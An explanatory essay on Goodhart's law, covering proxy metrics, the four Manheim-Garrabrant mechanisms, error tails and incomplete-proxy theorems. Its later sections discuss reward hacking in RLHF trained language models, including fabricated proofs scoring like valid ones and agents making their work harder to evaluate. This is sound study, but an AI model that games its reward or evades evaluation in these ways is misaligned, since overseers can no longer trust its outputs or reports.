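# Proxy metrics that diverge from their goals when optimised, and held-out outcome measures as a remedy

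## Goals, proxy metrics and what it means for them to diverge

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they want but cannot easily measure. Schools use test scores as a proxy for learning, and governments use gross domestic product as a proxy for welfare. When people try to raise the number, it can diverge from the goal, rising without a matching improvement in what it stands for. Economists and social scientists have discussed the problem since at least the 1970s, mostly under the name Goodhart's law. Researchers in machine learning now discuss it too, because training a model means improving a numerical score.

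In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth describes a university department that wants good research. Because good research is hard to recognise quickly, the department counts publications and rewards the people who have the most. At first, research improves along with the count. But researchers have limited time, and the count doesn't reflect how significant or original a paper is. They begin to sacrifice those qualities for volume, so the count keeps rising while the research gets worse. Eventually they send journals the same paper over and over with small changes.

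The department's *goal* is good research. A goal is what the people who set up a measure want more of, whether or not anyone can measure it. The publication count is the *proxy metric*, or proxy. Significance and originality are *unmentioned features*, which the goal depends on but the proxy does not count. If the department added citations and grant income, gave each measure a weight and combined them all into one score, the result would be a *composite measure*, which is still a proxy.

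*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process selects for high values of the proxy. A department that hires the most published of three hundred applicants applies more pressure than one that hires the most published of three. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) formalises this by giving every possible state of the world *s* a goal value *G(s)* and a proxy value *M(s)*. The decision-maker does not know *G* well enough to act on it, so they accept only states in which *M(s)* reaches some threshold *c*, and raising *c* increases the pressure.

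*Divergence* means that the proxy keeps rising under optimisation while the goal rises less, stops rising or falls. *Overoptimisation* is the stage of divergence at which more optimisation lowers the goal. A calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a researcher divides twelve months equally among *n* papers, and a paper that takes *m* months is worth √*m* − 1. The square root means that each extra month improves a paper by less than the one before, and the 1 is subtracted for the time other people spend refereeing and reading the paper. The year's research is then worth *n*(√(12/*n*) − 1), which simplifies to √(12*n*) − *n*.

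| Papers a year (proxy) | Months per paper | Worth of each paper | Worth of the year's research (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Between one paper and three, the proxy triples while the goal rises by about a fifth. The two have already diverged, but with little harm. Overoptimisation starts after the third paper. At six papers the goal is roughly back to its one-paper level, and at twelve it is zero. A real department would have only the paper counts in the first column, not the goal values in the last, so its records would show steady progress throughout.

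### Why people use proxies at all

Often nobody can measure the goal itself, or nobody can measure it in time. A paper's significance may take twenty years to become clear, but a hiring committee has to choose someone within months. The committee could ask experts to read everything the applicants have written, but that would take a lot of work, and the experts would disagree.

Other fields have the same difficulty. As Thomas and Uminsky point out in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (2020), people use pupils' test scores to judge which teachers are effective, and arrests to measure crime. Google treated the hours people spent watching YouTube as a sign of how happy they were with the videos. Guillaume Chaslot, an engineer who had worked on YouTube, later argued that this rewarded conspiracy theories, since a viewer who comes to believe that all other media are lying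 will keep watching YouTube. The example shows how reasonable a proxy can look when someone chooses it, although Chaslot's argument is about incentives and does not establish how happy viewers were.

For Neth, the real goal is worth finding out and pursuing if the resources this takes are worth less than the value people would lose by maximising the proxy. Sometimes that loss is small. A proxy can be what Neth calls "locally valid", meaning that near the starting point an increase in the proxy also increases the goal. The publication count in the table is locally valid up to three papers, so a department that stopped there would have benefited from using it. A gap between proxy and goal is therefore a weak argument by itself against using the proxy, because the size of the gap and how it changes as the proxy is optimised also matter.

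### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, worked on estimates of the demand for money, which is how much money the public would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the relationship looked quite stable. The Bank used that finding as one argument for ending direct limits on bank lending, because it could rely on interest rates alone if the demand for money was predictable. It adopted the new approach in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 broad money, which includes bank deposits that pay interest, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and Goodhart's equation broke down within a couple of years of being estimated.

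Goodhart attributes much of the growth in the money figures to the change of system, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits, though critics blamed lax policy. Banks bid deposit rates so high that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money. This kind of borrowing raises the money figures even though nobody has bought anything.

Similar equations failed in most developed countries in those years, and nearly always failed worst for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. Goodhart turned this into a joke for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, saying that a pattern economists have found in the data "will tend to collapse" when the authorities start using it to steer the economy. A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, identifies his paper on British monetary management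 as the first to mention "Goodhart's Law". The paper is mainly about the 1971 reform. Goodhart describes the experience of running the new system as "troublesome and at times unhappy" in the reprinted version (Goodhart, 1984, in *Problems of Monetary Management*).

Goodhart has never claimed much for the law. In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2015), he calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He contrasts it with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's worked-out argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy stop holding. He also concedes that an oil shock, a jump in inflation and a property boom and bust would have disturbed the equations anyway. The chosen indicators still did worst, but this pattern comes from a modest number of countries in a few very turbulent years, so it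 is suggestive but weak evidence for a law. Not everyone at the time drew Goodhart's conclusion. Broad money had surged and fallen back before inflation did the same, and nearly all British monetarists, the economists who saw the money supply as the main cause of inflation, became more convinced that broad money was the right thing to watch.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell, writing about the use of social statistics in public decisions, reached a related idea at about the same time, and Manheim and Garrabrant think he arguably came first. According to Campbell's law, the more heavily decision-makers rely on a quantitative indicator, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the social processes they wanted to monitor.

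The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people quote as Goodhart's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her paper on the spread of auditing in British universities. Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry credits her with the restatement.

These three formulations make different claims, so they need different evidence. Goodhart said that a statistical relationship would *tend* to collapse. Strathern's sentence drops the tendency and covers every measure. Taken literally, it is too strong, since a target can remain a somewhat useful measure for a long time. Only Campbell's second clause implies that the goal itself gets worse, so it comes closest to describing overoptimisation. None of the three specifies how much pressure on a measure produces these effects.

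Manheim and Garrabrant complain that people use Goodhart's law so broadly that its meaning is unclear. They say a "Goodhart effect" occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and they distinguish four mechanisms that can produce one. Divergence is broader and includes the mild case in the first two rows of the table, where proxy and goal still rise together but at different rates.

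### Poor measures, false reports and changed values

People often use "Goodhart's law" for any disappointment with a number. Some of those disappointments have different causes and need different remedies.

A measure that was poor from the start is a different problem from a proxy that diverges. Psychologists say such a measure lacks *construct validity*, meaning that it measures something other than what its name suggests. Thomas and Uminsky describe a study of medical records by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, who looked for the factors that best predicted a future stroke. Several of the strongest made no medical sense, among them accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies. The records showed who had gone to a doctor, received the right tests and ended up with a stroke code on their chart, rather than who had suffered a stroke, so the model was largely picking out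 people who use a lot of health care. The stroke variable was misleading even though nobody had optimised it, whereas a proxy that diverges was informative before optimisation began.

It can be hard to tell an invalid measure from a tolerable one that fails once people optimise for it. At least 22 American states have used software that grades essays mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling. Those features may well correlate with quality among essays that students write in good faith, but computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words also scores well. Deciding which kind of measure the software provides requires checking how well its scores agreed with expert judgement before anyone had a reason to game them.

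Fraud differs from divergence because the reported number is false. Teachers and principals in Georgia, Texas and several other American states altered pupils' test scores after education policy made those scores a measure of teachers' performance. At Wells Fargo, where managers pressed staff to sell each customer more products, employees opened 3.5 million deposit and credit card accounts without the customers' consent. When a metric diverges from its goal, the reported number can still be accurate. Every paper on the department's list exists, and an auditor who checked them all would find nothing wrong. Some writers draw the line elsewhere, and Manheim and Garrabrant count a teacher who changes grades as one variety of Goodhart effect. Although pressure encourages both fraud and divergence, the distinction is worth keeping because better auditing can catch invented papers but doesn't stop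 a department from publishing trivial ones.

The two were mixed together in English hospitals in the 2000s. The government set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some hospitals responded by cancelling scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room, and some made patients wait outside in queues of ambulances. Official figures showed 90% of patients being seen within four hours, but Thomas and Uminsky report that only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been. False records could explain some of that gap, and so could patients' faulty memories, or time in an ambulance that patients counted and the hospital did not. The cancelled operations would not show up in either figure, but they are divergence in the strict sense, because they really did shorten emergency waits by taking staff away from patients whom the target left out.

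The last of these neighbouring problems is *value capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's term for what happens when people come to care about the number itself. For example, a researcher who entered her field out of curiosity may find ten years later that her goal is now a longer publication list. In Neth's summary, Nguyen objects that the metric distorts people's values. Neth agrees that something has gone wrong in such cases, but notes that a proxy may still be useful on balance, and so asks separately when maximising it leads to bad outcomes.

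Divergence and value capture can each occur without the other. A cynical researcher who publishes many thin papers to get promoted, and knows they are thin, produces divergence without value capture. Someone who walks for her health and grows attached to her daily step count has undergone some value capture, but her health may still be improving. The combination is worse than either alone, because people who have stopped caring about the goal are unlikely to notice when the proxy diverges from it.

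Nobody can tell these problems apart by looking at the proxy alone. A *held-out outcome measure* is a measure of the goal that is not used for selection, reward or training and does not share the proxy's errors. If a school's funding depends on one exam, a second exam that carries no reward for pupils, teachers or the school can show whether the pupils have learned more or only become better at the first exam.

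## Four ways optimisation breaks the link between measure and goal

A second exam can show that a school's results have drifted from what its pupils know, but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial, which Garrabrant first set out in a blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Several often operate together, but they are easier to understand one at a time. Scores for fairness and cooperation can illustrate each mechanism.

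### Regressional: high scores are partly luck

In the regressional mechanism, selecting for a high proxy also selects for a gap between the proxy and the goal. Suppose a bank wants a credit model that treats two groups of applicants equally well. It computes a fairness score for each candidate model on a sample of past applicants, but a different sample would have produced somewhat different scores. If the bank picks the model with the highest score, that model will tend to be fairer than average, but its score will also tend to overstate its fairness because of chance in the sample. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) sets out a procedure to account for this variation, in which analysts refit and retest models on many resampled versions of the data and look at the whole spread of results.

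The size of the effect is easy to derive. Let *G* be a model's true fairness relative to the average candidate, *X* the sampling error, and *M* = *G* + *X* the score. Assume that *G* and *X* are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now take a model that scores 4. Since *G* and *X* have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, there is no reason to credit one with more of the 4 than the other, so each has an expected value of 2. The general formula is

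E[*G* | *M* = *m*] = *m* × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*X*)).

A model that scores 6 has an expected fairness of 3, so the score overstates the gain by a factor of two, but a higher score still means higher expected fairness. The same holds if the bank compares more models and picks the one with the highest score.

| Models compared | Expected top score | Expected true fairness of the top scorer | Expected fairness of the truly fairest model |
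|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect is unavoidable when a measure is inexact. In his post, Garrabrant also calls it by far the most benign of the four, and advises choosing the option with the highest score anyway while expecting its true value to be lower than the score. In the terms used so far, the measure diverges from the goal without overoptimisation.

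### Extremal: the old relationship stops at the edge of the data

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) scores language models by the share of rounds in which they cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both do better if both cooperate. If a developer used a similar score to choose trading agents, the early agents might cooperate in 20% to 60% of rounds. The better scorers among them would keep their agreements and share information about faulty goods, which would benefit customers. But an agent that cooperated in nearly every round would also agree when a rival proposed keeping prices high. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation between language models, warns that cooperation among agents that disregard everyone else can amount to collusion and reduce collective welfare.

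The developer's evidence was sound for the agents it came from. Extremal failure happens because selection moves into a region where nobody has observed how the proxy relates to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two cases. In the first, one relationship holds everywhere but people used too simple an approximation of it, such as a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. In the second, the relationship itself changes past some point, as it does for the trading agents once the only way left to cooperate more is to collude.

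Garrabrant gives a geometric version in which the proxy and the goal are positively correlated, but only combinations inside a large circle around the average are possible. Someone who samples a few points and keeps the one with the highest proxy will usually get a good goal value too. With enough samples, they will approach the point on the circle where the proxy is highest. The circle's boundary determines the goal value there, which is only average despite the correlation.

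### Causal: raising the number by another route

De Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, simulated a network of 80 agents that a language model tries to persuade to cooperate. An agent's probability of cooperating is

σ(−0.25 + 2.1*p* + 0.85*es*),

where *p* is the agent's disposition to help others, *e* its accumulated exposure to persuasion, *s* its susceptibility, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability. The average agent starts with *p* = 0.42 and *s* = 0.55. With no exposure, it cooperates 65% of the time. An exposure of 2 raises this to 83% and leaves its disposition exactly where it was. To reach 83% without persuasion, its disposition would have to rise to about 0.87.

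If the goal is a population disposed to help, the cooperation rate is a reasonable proxy as long as nobody is persuading anyone. An observer who picks the most cooperative of several unexposed groups will tend to pick one with helpful members. But if an organiser raises the rate by persuasion, a high rate no longer indicates helpful members. In De Curtò and de Zarzà's simulation, a persuader free to maximise cooperation reached a rate of 87%, against 77% for one working under restrictions, and average exposure was 1.24 against 0.14. They wrote persuasion into the formula as a separate term, so the result illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence that persuasion works this way on real agents.

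Garrabrant's test for the causal mechanism is whether people intervene to produce high scores, since the mechanism disappears when they only choose among existing cases. Manheim and Garrabrant add that it can occur even when people understand the system correctly. An energy company may have a correct model of how wind speed varies across a region, but if it builds many windmills in the windiest part, they can slow the wind there enough to invalidate the model.

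### Adversarial: someone else wants the number to be high

A vendor selling a credit model benefits from a good fairness score, whether or not the vendor cares about fairness. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes two ways to get one. A designer can keep one fairness metric and try it on different attributes of the applicants until a flattering result appears, or keep the attributes and switch between metrics. The paper treats the first as a form of p-hacking, which means running many statistical tests and reporting the one that succeeds.

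The arithmetic is similar to that in the bank example. If a vendor evaluates one model in 20 defensible ways, with independent errors of standard deviation 1, the best result will on average be 1.9 above the true score. Real evaluations of the same model share some of their errors, so the gain would usually be smaller. Unlike the bank, which found fairer models by searching more of them, the vendor changes only the reported score by trying more evaluations. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) shows that evaluation choices alone can greatly change a single model's fairness score. It proposes a "multiverse analysis", in which the analyst runs the evaluation under every combination of reasonable choices and examines all the results.

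The other party sometimes already has its own aims, and in other cases the person who set up the measure creates the motive by attaching a reward. Manheim and Garrabrant call the second case a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

Garrabrant considers the adversarial mechanism the main one behind the original Goodhart's law. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's post, objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that the law doesn't seem to have been about regressional effects. Both objections are fair. An adversary can work through any of the other three mechanisms, so calling a case adversarial identifies who made the measure and goal diverge, but not how. If regressional effects are included, almost every choice based on an estimate is an instance of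 Goodhart's law.

### How the tails of the error decide the outcome

The bank could trust its highest scores because huge errors almost never occur under a normal distribution. When such errors occur occasionally, tightening selection can undo the gains from selecting. In one example, the score has no fixed maximum and candidates' goal values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The score equals the goal value for 999 candidates in every 1,000. For the remaining one, a data error adds 2 points, regardless of the candidate's goal value. The correlation between score and goal across all candidates is 0.98.

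| Share of candidates selected | Average goal value of those selected |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.95 |
| Top 3% | 0.97 |
| Top 1% | 0.95 |
| Top 0.2% | 0.75 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.50 |

Everyone in the top 0.1% is there because of a data error, so as a group they are no better than randomly chosen candidates.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out what happens under several standard distributions, mostly assuming that the error is independent of the goal. The result depends on the error's *tail*, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. Suppose the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, which makes extreme values relatively common. As selection becomes stricter, the average goal of those selected rises, then falls sharply and ends where it would have been with no selection. With an exponential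 error, whose tail is thinner, the average rises to a plateau and stays there. If the goal has a power-law tail too, the thicker of the two tails determines the outcome, and the score remains an excellent guide when the goal's tail is thicker.

They draw a rough warning from the power-law case: with a correlation of 0.9 between score and goal, selecting more strictly than about the top half can be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The warning doesn't hold in general. For the correlation in the table, it implies a limit of about the top 22%, but selection kept helping down to about the top 3%. In one of their examples, where the goal also follows a power law, selection becomes harmful only at around the top one in four million.

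In all these cases the average goal value falls back towards that of a random draw but never below it. A candidate with a high goal value needs a smaller error in its favour to pass a threshold than one with a low value, so if the error is independent of the goal, those that pass cannot be worse on average than the whole field. Selection can do worse than chance only if the error depends on the goal. That could easily happen at the bank. Its least fair models might approve so few people from one group that the bank has only a handful of repayment records for judging those models. The least fair models would then have the largest errors, and a long search for high scores would find them.

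*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and defines the possible outcomes by what happens to the goal as the threshold on the score keeps rising.

| Regime | What happens as selection gets stricter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The score stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum | Goal with a thicker tail than the error |
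| Benign | The score stops distinguishing among top scorers, but the goal still approaches its maximum | Normal goal, normal error |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum | Goal between 0 and 1, power-law error independent of the goal |
| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum | Thick-tailed error that is largest where the goal is low |

The 2025 paper defines "strong" much more strictly than El-Mhamdi and Hoang do. They use the word when score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers, which can happen with independent errors.

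For normal distributions, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that dependence between the goal and the error changes how much the expected goal rises with the threshold, but not whether it keeps rising. They prove this for a goal that varies more than the error. If the goal has variance *a*, the error has variance *b*, and their covariance is *c*, the expected goal of candidates scoring above a high threshold *m* is approximately *m*(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*). With *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, this is half the threshold, the same ratio as for the bank. The correlation between score and goal among top scorers still shrinks to zero as the threshold rises, because nearly all the candidates who pass a very high threshold score just above it, and such small differences in score are little help in identifying the better candidates.

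Their example of the strong regime combines a thick-tailed error with a link that makes large errors go with low goal values. The expected goal then shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*^(*b*−1), where *b* now measures how thin the error's tail is. Doubling the threshold *m* cuts the expected goal to a quarter if *b* is 3, and to an eighth if *b* is 4. A thinner tail therefore makes the expected goal shrink faster, the opposite of what happens with independent errors, because under this link a huge error requires an even lower goal value when the tail is thin.

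El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already shown that optimising a measure can be ruinous when its error depends on the goal. In a case they constructed, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thickest where the goal is worst, so the expected goal falls without limit as the measure rises. They also simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimate how much past recommendations shape a user's tastes. Estimated and actual satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 candidate algorithms, but the algorithm with the highest estimate, 61,099, achieved an actual satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best algorithm.

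### Why a limit on drift may not help

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a reward model on human judgements to score outputs, then train the language model to produce outputs that score well. Because the reward model makes mistakes, they usually subtract a penalty for moving far from the original model. They measure this distance by KL divergence, the average of log(*P*/*Q*) over the new model's outputs, where *P* and *Q* are an output's probabilities under the new and original models. They hope the penalty will keep the new model from producing outputs where the reward model's scores are most wrong.

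*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the penalty cannot guarantee this if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. Suppose one in 100,000 of a model's outputs is something the reward model mistakenly scores at 1,000,000. That adds 10 to the model's average reward. If the original model produced such outputs once in a trillion, which is possible under a heavy tail, the change adds only about 0.00015 to the KL divergence. If rewards followed an exponential distribution, the original probability would be about *e* to the power of minus a million, and the same change would add about 10. With heavy-tailed error, a model can therefore get arbitrarily high reward with almost no penalty while its outputs are on average no better than the original model's.

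This proves that such models exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises expected quality without limit. When they examined two fairly small open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. A direct search for token sequences with extreme rewards found none that would give a model much reward with little KL divergence, though nobody can search all the possible sequences.

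However, light tails are not enough without independence, and Kwa and colleagues think independence fails in practice. In one of their examples, quality is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 for outputs of middling quality (between −1 and 1) and zero for all others, so it averages zero at every level of quality. But a score of 10 is far more likely to come from a middling output with a large error than from an output whose quality is 10, so even the strictest selection yields quality no higher than 1.

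Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue from this mathematics that the strong regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the gap between a formal objective and what developers want can grow in many directions that the objective leaves unconstrained. They add that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers should limit optimisation on principle. They are right about the difficulty of locating it, because finding the tail of the error would require measuring the goal. But not knowing the tail also makes it hard to say which regime is the default. A thick-tailed error alone returns the goal to its starting level. For the goal to fall below that level, the error must also be largest where the goal is worst. Maier and colleagues give reasons to fear this but don't show that it is typical.

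### Does optimising an imperfect proxy always do harm?

In the essay *Constructing Goodhart*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth looked for a simple model in which optimising a proxy is worse than not optimising at all. Wentworth found such a model surprisingly hard to construct. Adding unrelated noise of roughly constant size to the proxy doesn't make optimising it harmful, as the bank's case showed.

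Wentworth uses an old story about Soviet nail factories that were judged on the number of nails they made, so they made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. If managers use the count only to decide how many machines to run, this does no harm, because extra machines affect value only through the number of nails. Using the count to choose the mould is riskier, since a smaller mould yields more nails by making each one smaller. But a factory that started with a randomly chosen mould might be making giant, useless nails, in which case a smaller mould would improve both number and size.

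Harm becomes likely once the factory has made all the easy improvements and cannot improve one quality without worsening another. Economists call this position Pareto optimal, and Wentworth expects most real organisations to be near it. From there, making more nails must make them smaller or weaker. The overall effect can still be good for a while if perfectionist managers had been making too few nails.

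Commenters on the essay make the argument geometrically. Someone wants to maximise *x* + *y* within a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and uses *x* as the proxy. Starting from *x* = 0 and *y* = 0.71, raising *x* alone lifts the sum from 0.71 to 1.41, where the point meets the circle. Raising *x* further requires lowering *y*, and at *x* = 1 the sum has dropped to 1. That is overoptimisation, but the final result is still better than the starting point. If the starting point had been the best point, raising *x* would only have lowered the sum.

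So the general claim is too strong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also rejects it, noting that the effects depend on the measure, the available choices and the environment. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the dependence on optimisation pressure. In its model, an agent with only modest information about the true reward causes a catastrophe if it is capable enough. Yet for any amount of information, there is a proxy that improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently limited, a result the paper names "Goldilocks' Law". The theorem guarantees that a useful proxy exists, but it does not show how to find one or how much capability is too much.

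### Better measures and changed incentives

More accurate measurement reduces regressional error. If the bank tested its models on samples four times as large, the variance of the error would fall from 1 to 0.25, and a score of 4 would imply an expected fairness of 3.2 instead of 2. Garrabrant also suggests choosing the model with one proxy, then estimating how good it is with a second proxy whose error is independent.

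Better measurement also helps with extremal and causal failures, but more data of the same kind doesn't. The developer of trading agents needs to observe highly cooperative agents and record what their customers pay. Until then, Garrabrant advises stopping short of the extreme, for example by *quantilisation*, which means picking at random from the top few per cent instead of taking the maximum. The organiser who wants helpful agents could measure cooperation after the persuasion has stopped and its effects have worn off.

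An adversary may respond to a better measure by finding another way to game the evaluation. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two situations. In its "Goodhart regime", an agent shifts effort towards whatever the evaluation covers, and widening the coverage improves results. In its "Campbell regime", the agent also spends effort on making its work harder to evaluate, so the coverage shrinks. The paper presents its account of the second regime as conjecture, but the vendor's case shows why the distinction matters. A full multiverse analysis would stop the vendor from picking one flattering evaluation, but the vendor would still have a reason to look for another trick.

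Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, treats choosing a measure that fits the goal and preventing people from gaming it as two separate problems. To prevent gaming, Manheim suggests keeping the measure secret, randomising its components, or settling some of its details only after people have acted. These methods make gaming less rewarding, but they also make the measure somewhat less transparent and can make it seem less fair. In an earlier version of the paper, *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) warns that secrecy becomes less effective as people see who gets rewarded. The earlier version also suggests rewarding people for reaching a standard instead of for the highest possible score. A salesperson with a fixed bonus for meeting a target has less reason to alienate customers for one more sale. But standards also change behaviour. After regulators capped flight crews'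 working hours, airlines began scheduling crews as close to the cap as they could.

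## When optimising an incomplete measure makes things worse

Optimising a proxy can do harm because of what the proxy leaves out, even if it accurately measures everything it includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this problem in a general model and illustrates it with a company that ranks content. The company cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the company optimises only revenue and engagement quality.

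### Why unmentioned features fall to their minimum

The model describes the world by a list of numbers *s*, one for each feature that the goal depends on. More of any feature is better. The argument has three premises:

- **Resources are limited.** A cost function *C* determines which states are possible, namely those with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0. More of any feature always costs more. Each feature also has a floor, the lowest value it can take.
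- **The proxy is incomplete.** It rises with every feature it counts and ignores at least one other.
- **Optimisation is complete.** It continues until the proxy is as high as resources allow. The model assumes nothing about the route it takes.

If the process settles at some state *s*\*, every unmentioned feature is therefore at its floor there. Suppose instead that an unmentioned feature *k* were still above its floor. Lowering it by a small amount ε would leave the proxy unchanged and free some resources, which could be used to raise a counted feature *j* by some small amount δ. The new state, *s*\* − ε**e**ₖ + δ**e**ⱼ, where **e**ₖ is the list with a 1 in place *k* and 0 everywhere else, is possible and has a higher proxy value, so *s*\* was not the maximum.

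In the company's case, the goal is the sum of the four features. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the features can add up to at most 100. Suppose that no feature can fall below zero and that the company starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
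| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The goal falls below its starting level only at the very end of the proxy's rise, when the company gives up the last of its diversity and well-being to raise the proxy by another 0.1.

The premise about resources is a strong one. If more of every feature always requires more resources, then cutting any feature the proxy omits must free resources that the optimiser can use. That may be false for the company, because unhappy users might leave and advertising revenue would fall. Some user well-being would then be an input to the proxy, and even a company that cared only about the proxy would preserve it. The theorem covers features that compete with the proxy for resources, so anyone applying it has to identify them.

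Language models are a plausible case of such competition. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe reward models as a lossy compression of what people want, in which very different outputs can get the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated one may score equally well, and if the fabricated one is easier to produce, training will favour it.

### When the loss outweighs the gain

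Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that driving an unmentioned feature to its floor "may not even be suboptimal", since the feature might matter too little to justify the resources it uses. To prove that harm follows, they add a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*. It requires that, for any level *u*, the set of all states that satisfy *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and have a goal value of at least *u* is closed and bounded when the floors are ignored. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually run out of resources or push the goal below *u*. This tends to happen when returns diminish and each further improvement takes more resources.

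Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness holds exactly when incomplete proxies can do unlimited harm. For any incomplete proxy, any feature it omits and any goal value *u*, however bad, there is a floor for that feature low enough that full optimisation brings the goal down to *u* or below. The main step repeats the earlier swap, starting from the state with the highest proxy value among those with a goal value of at least *u*. If the floor is low enough, trading away a little more of the omitted feature raises the proxy further, so full optimisation must end outside that set of states.

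Neth tests the condition on a smaller example with two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. The goal is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x*, and the possible states are those with 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20 and neither feature below 0. The best state is about (3.32, 3.32), where the goal is 6.64. Fully optimising the proxy pushes *y* to 0. Because 2^0 = 1, 2^*x* can then reach 19, so *x* ends at about 4.25. The table follows one route from (3, 3), on which *y* falls only when *x* cannot rise otherwise.

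| Happiness *x* (proxy) | Beauty *y* | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

From (2, 2), *x* can rise to 4 before *y* has to fall, which lifts the goal from 4 to 6. After that the route is the same and ends at the same place. Overoptimisation occurs from both starting points, but it leaves someone who began at (3, 3) worse off than at the start and someone who began at (2, 2) slightly better off.

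Neth objects that Compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it holds in this example wherever the process starts, so it can't be used to tell the harmful case from the beneficial one. The theorem guarantees harm only if the floor on beauty is low enough, and a floor of zero is too high for someone starting at (2, 2) to be harmed. If beauty could fall to −1, the goal would end at 3.29, below its starting value. If beauty could fall to −100, the goal would end at about −95.7, although happiness would be only 0.07 higher than with a floor of zero.

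Compactness is too strong because it excludes every goal that has a worst possible value. If that value is 0, then every state with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 has a goal value of at least 0, and the set of these states extends downwards without limit. Neth replaces the goal *x* + *y* with 1/(1 + *e*^−(*x*+*y*)), which ranks all states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. Compactness fails for this new goal, yet optimising happiness still lowers the goal value from 0.998 to 0.986 for someone who starts at (3, 3).

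Both objections show that Compactness fails as a test of whether optimisation will leave people worse off. They don't refute the theorem, which concerns unlimited harm, because harm is limited when the goal has a worst possible value.

### Neth's two replacement conditions

*Minimal Balance* holds if every possible state that maximises the goal has at least one unmentioned feature above its floor. Fully optimising the proxy puts all the unmentioned features at their floors, so it cannot reach the best state when Minimal Balance holds. The condition holds in the example because the best state has 3.32 of beauty. Neth motivates the condition by comparing the features to people bargaining over fixed resources, where a good settlement would rarely leave everyone absent from the talks with nothing.

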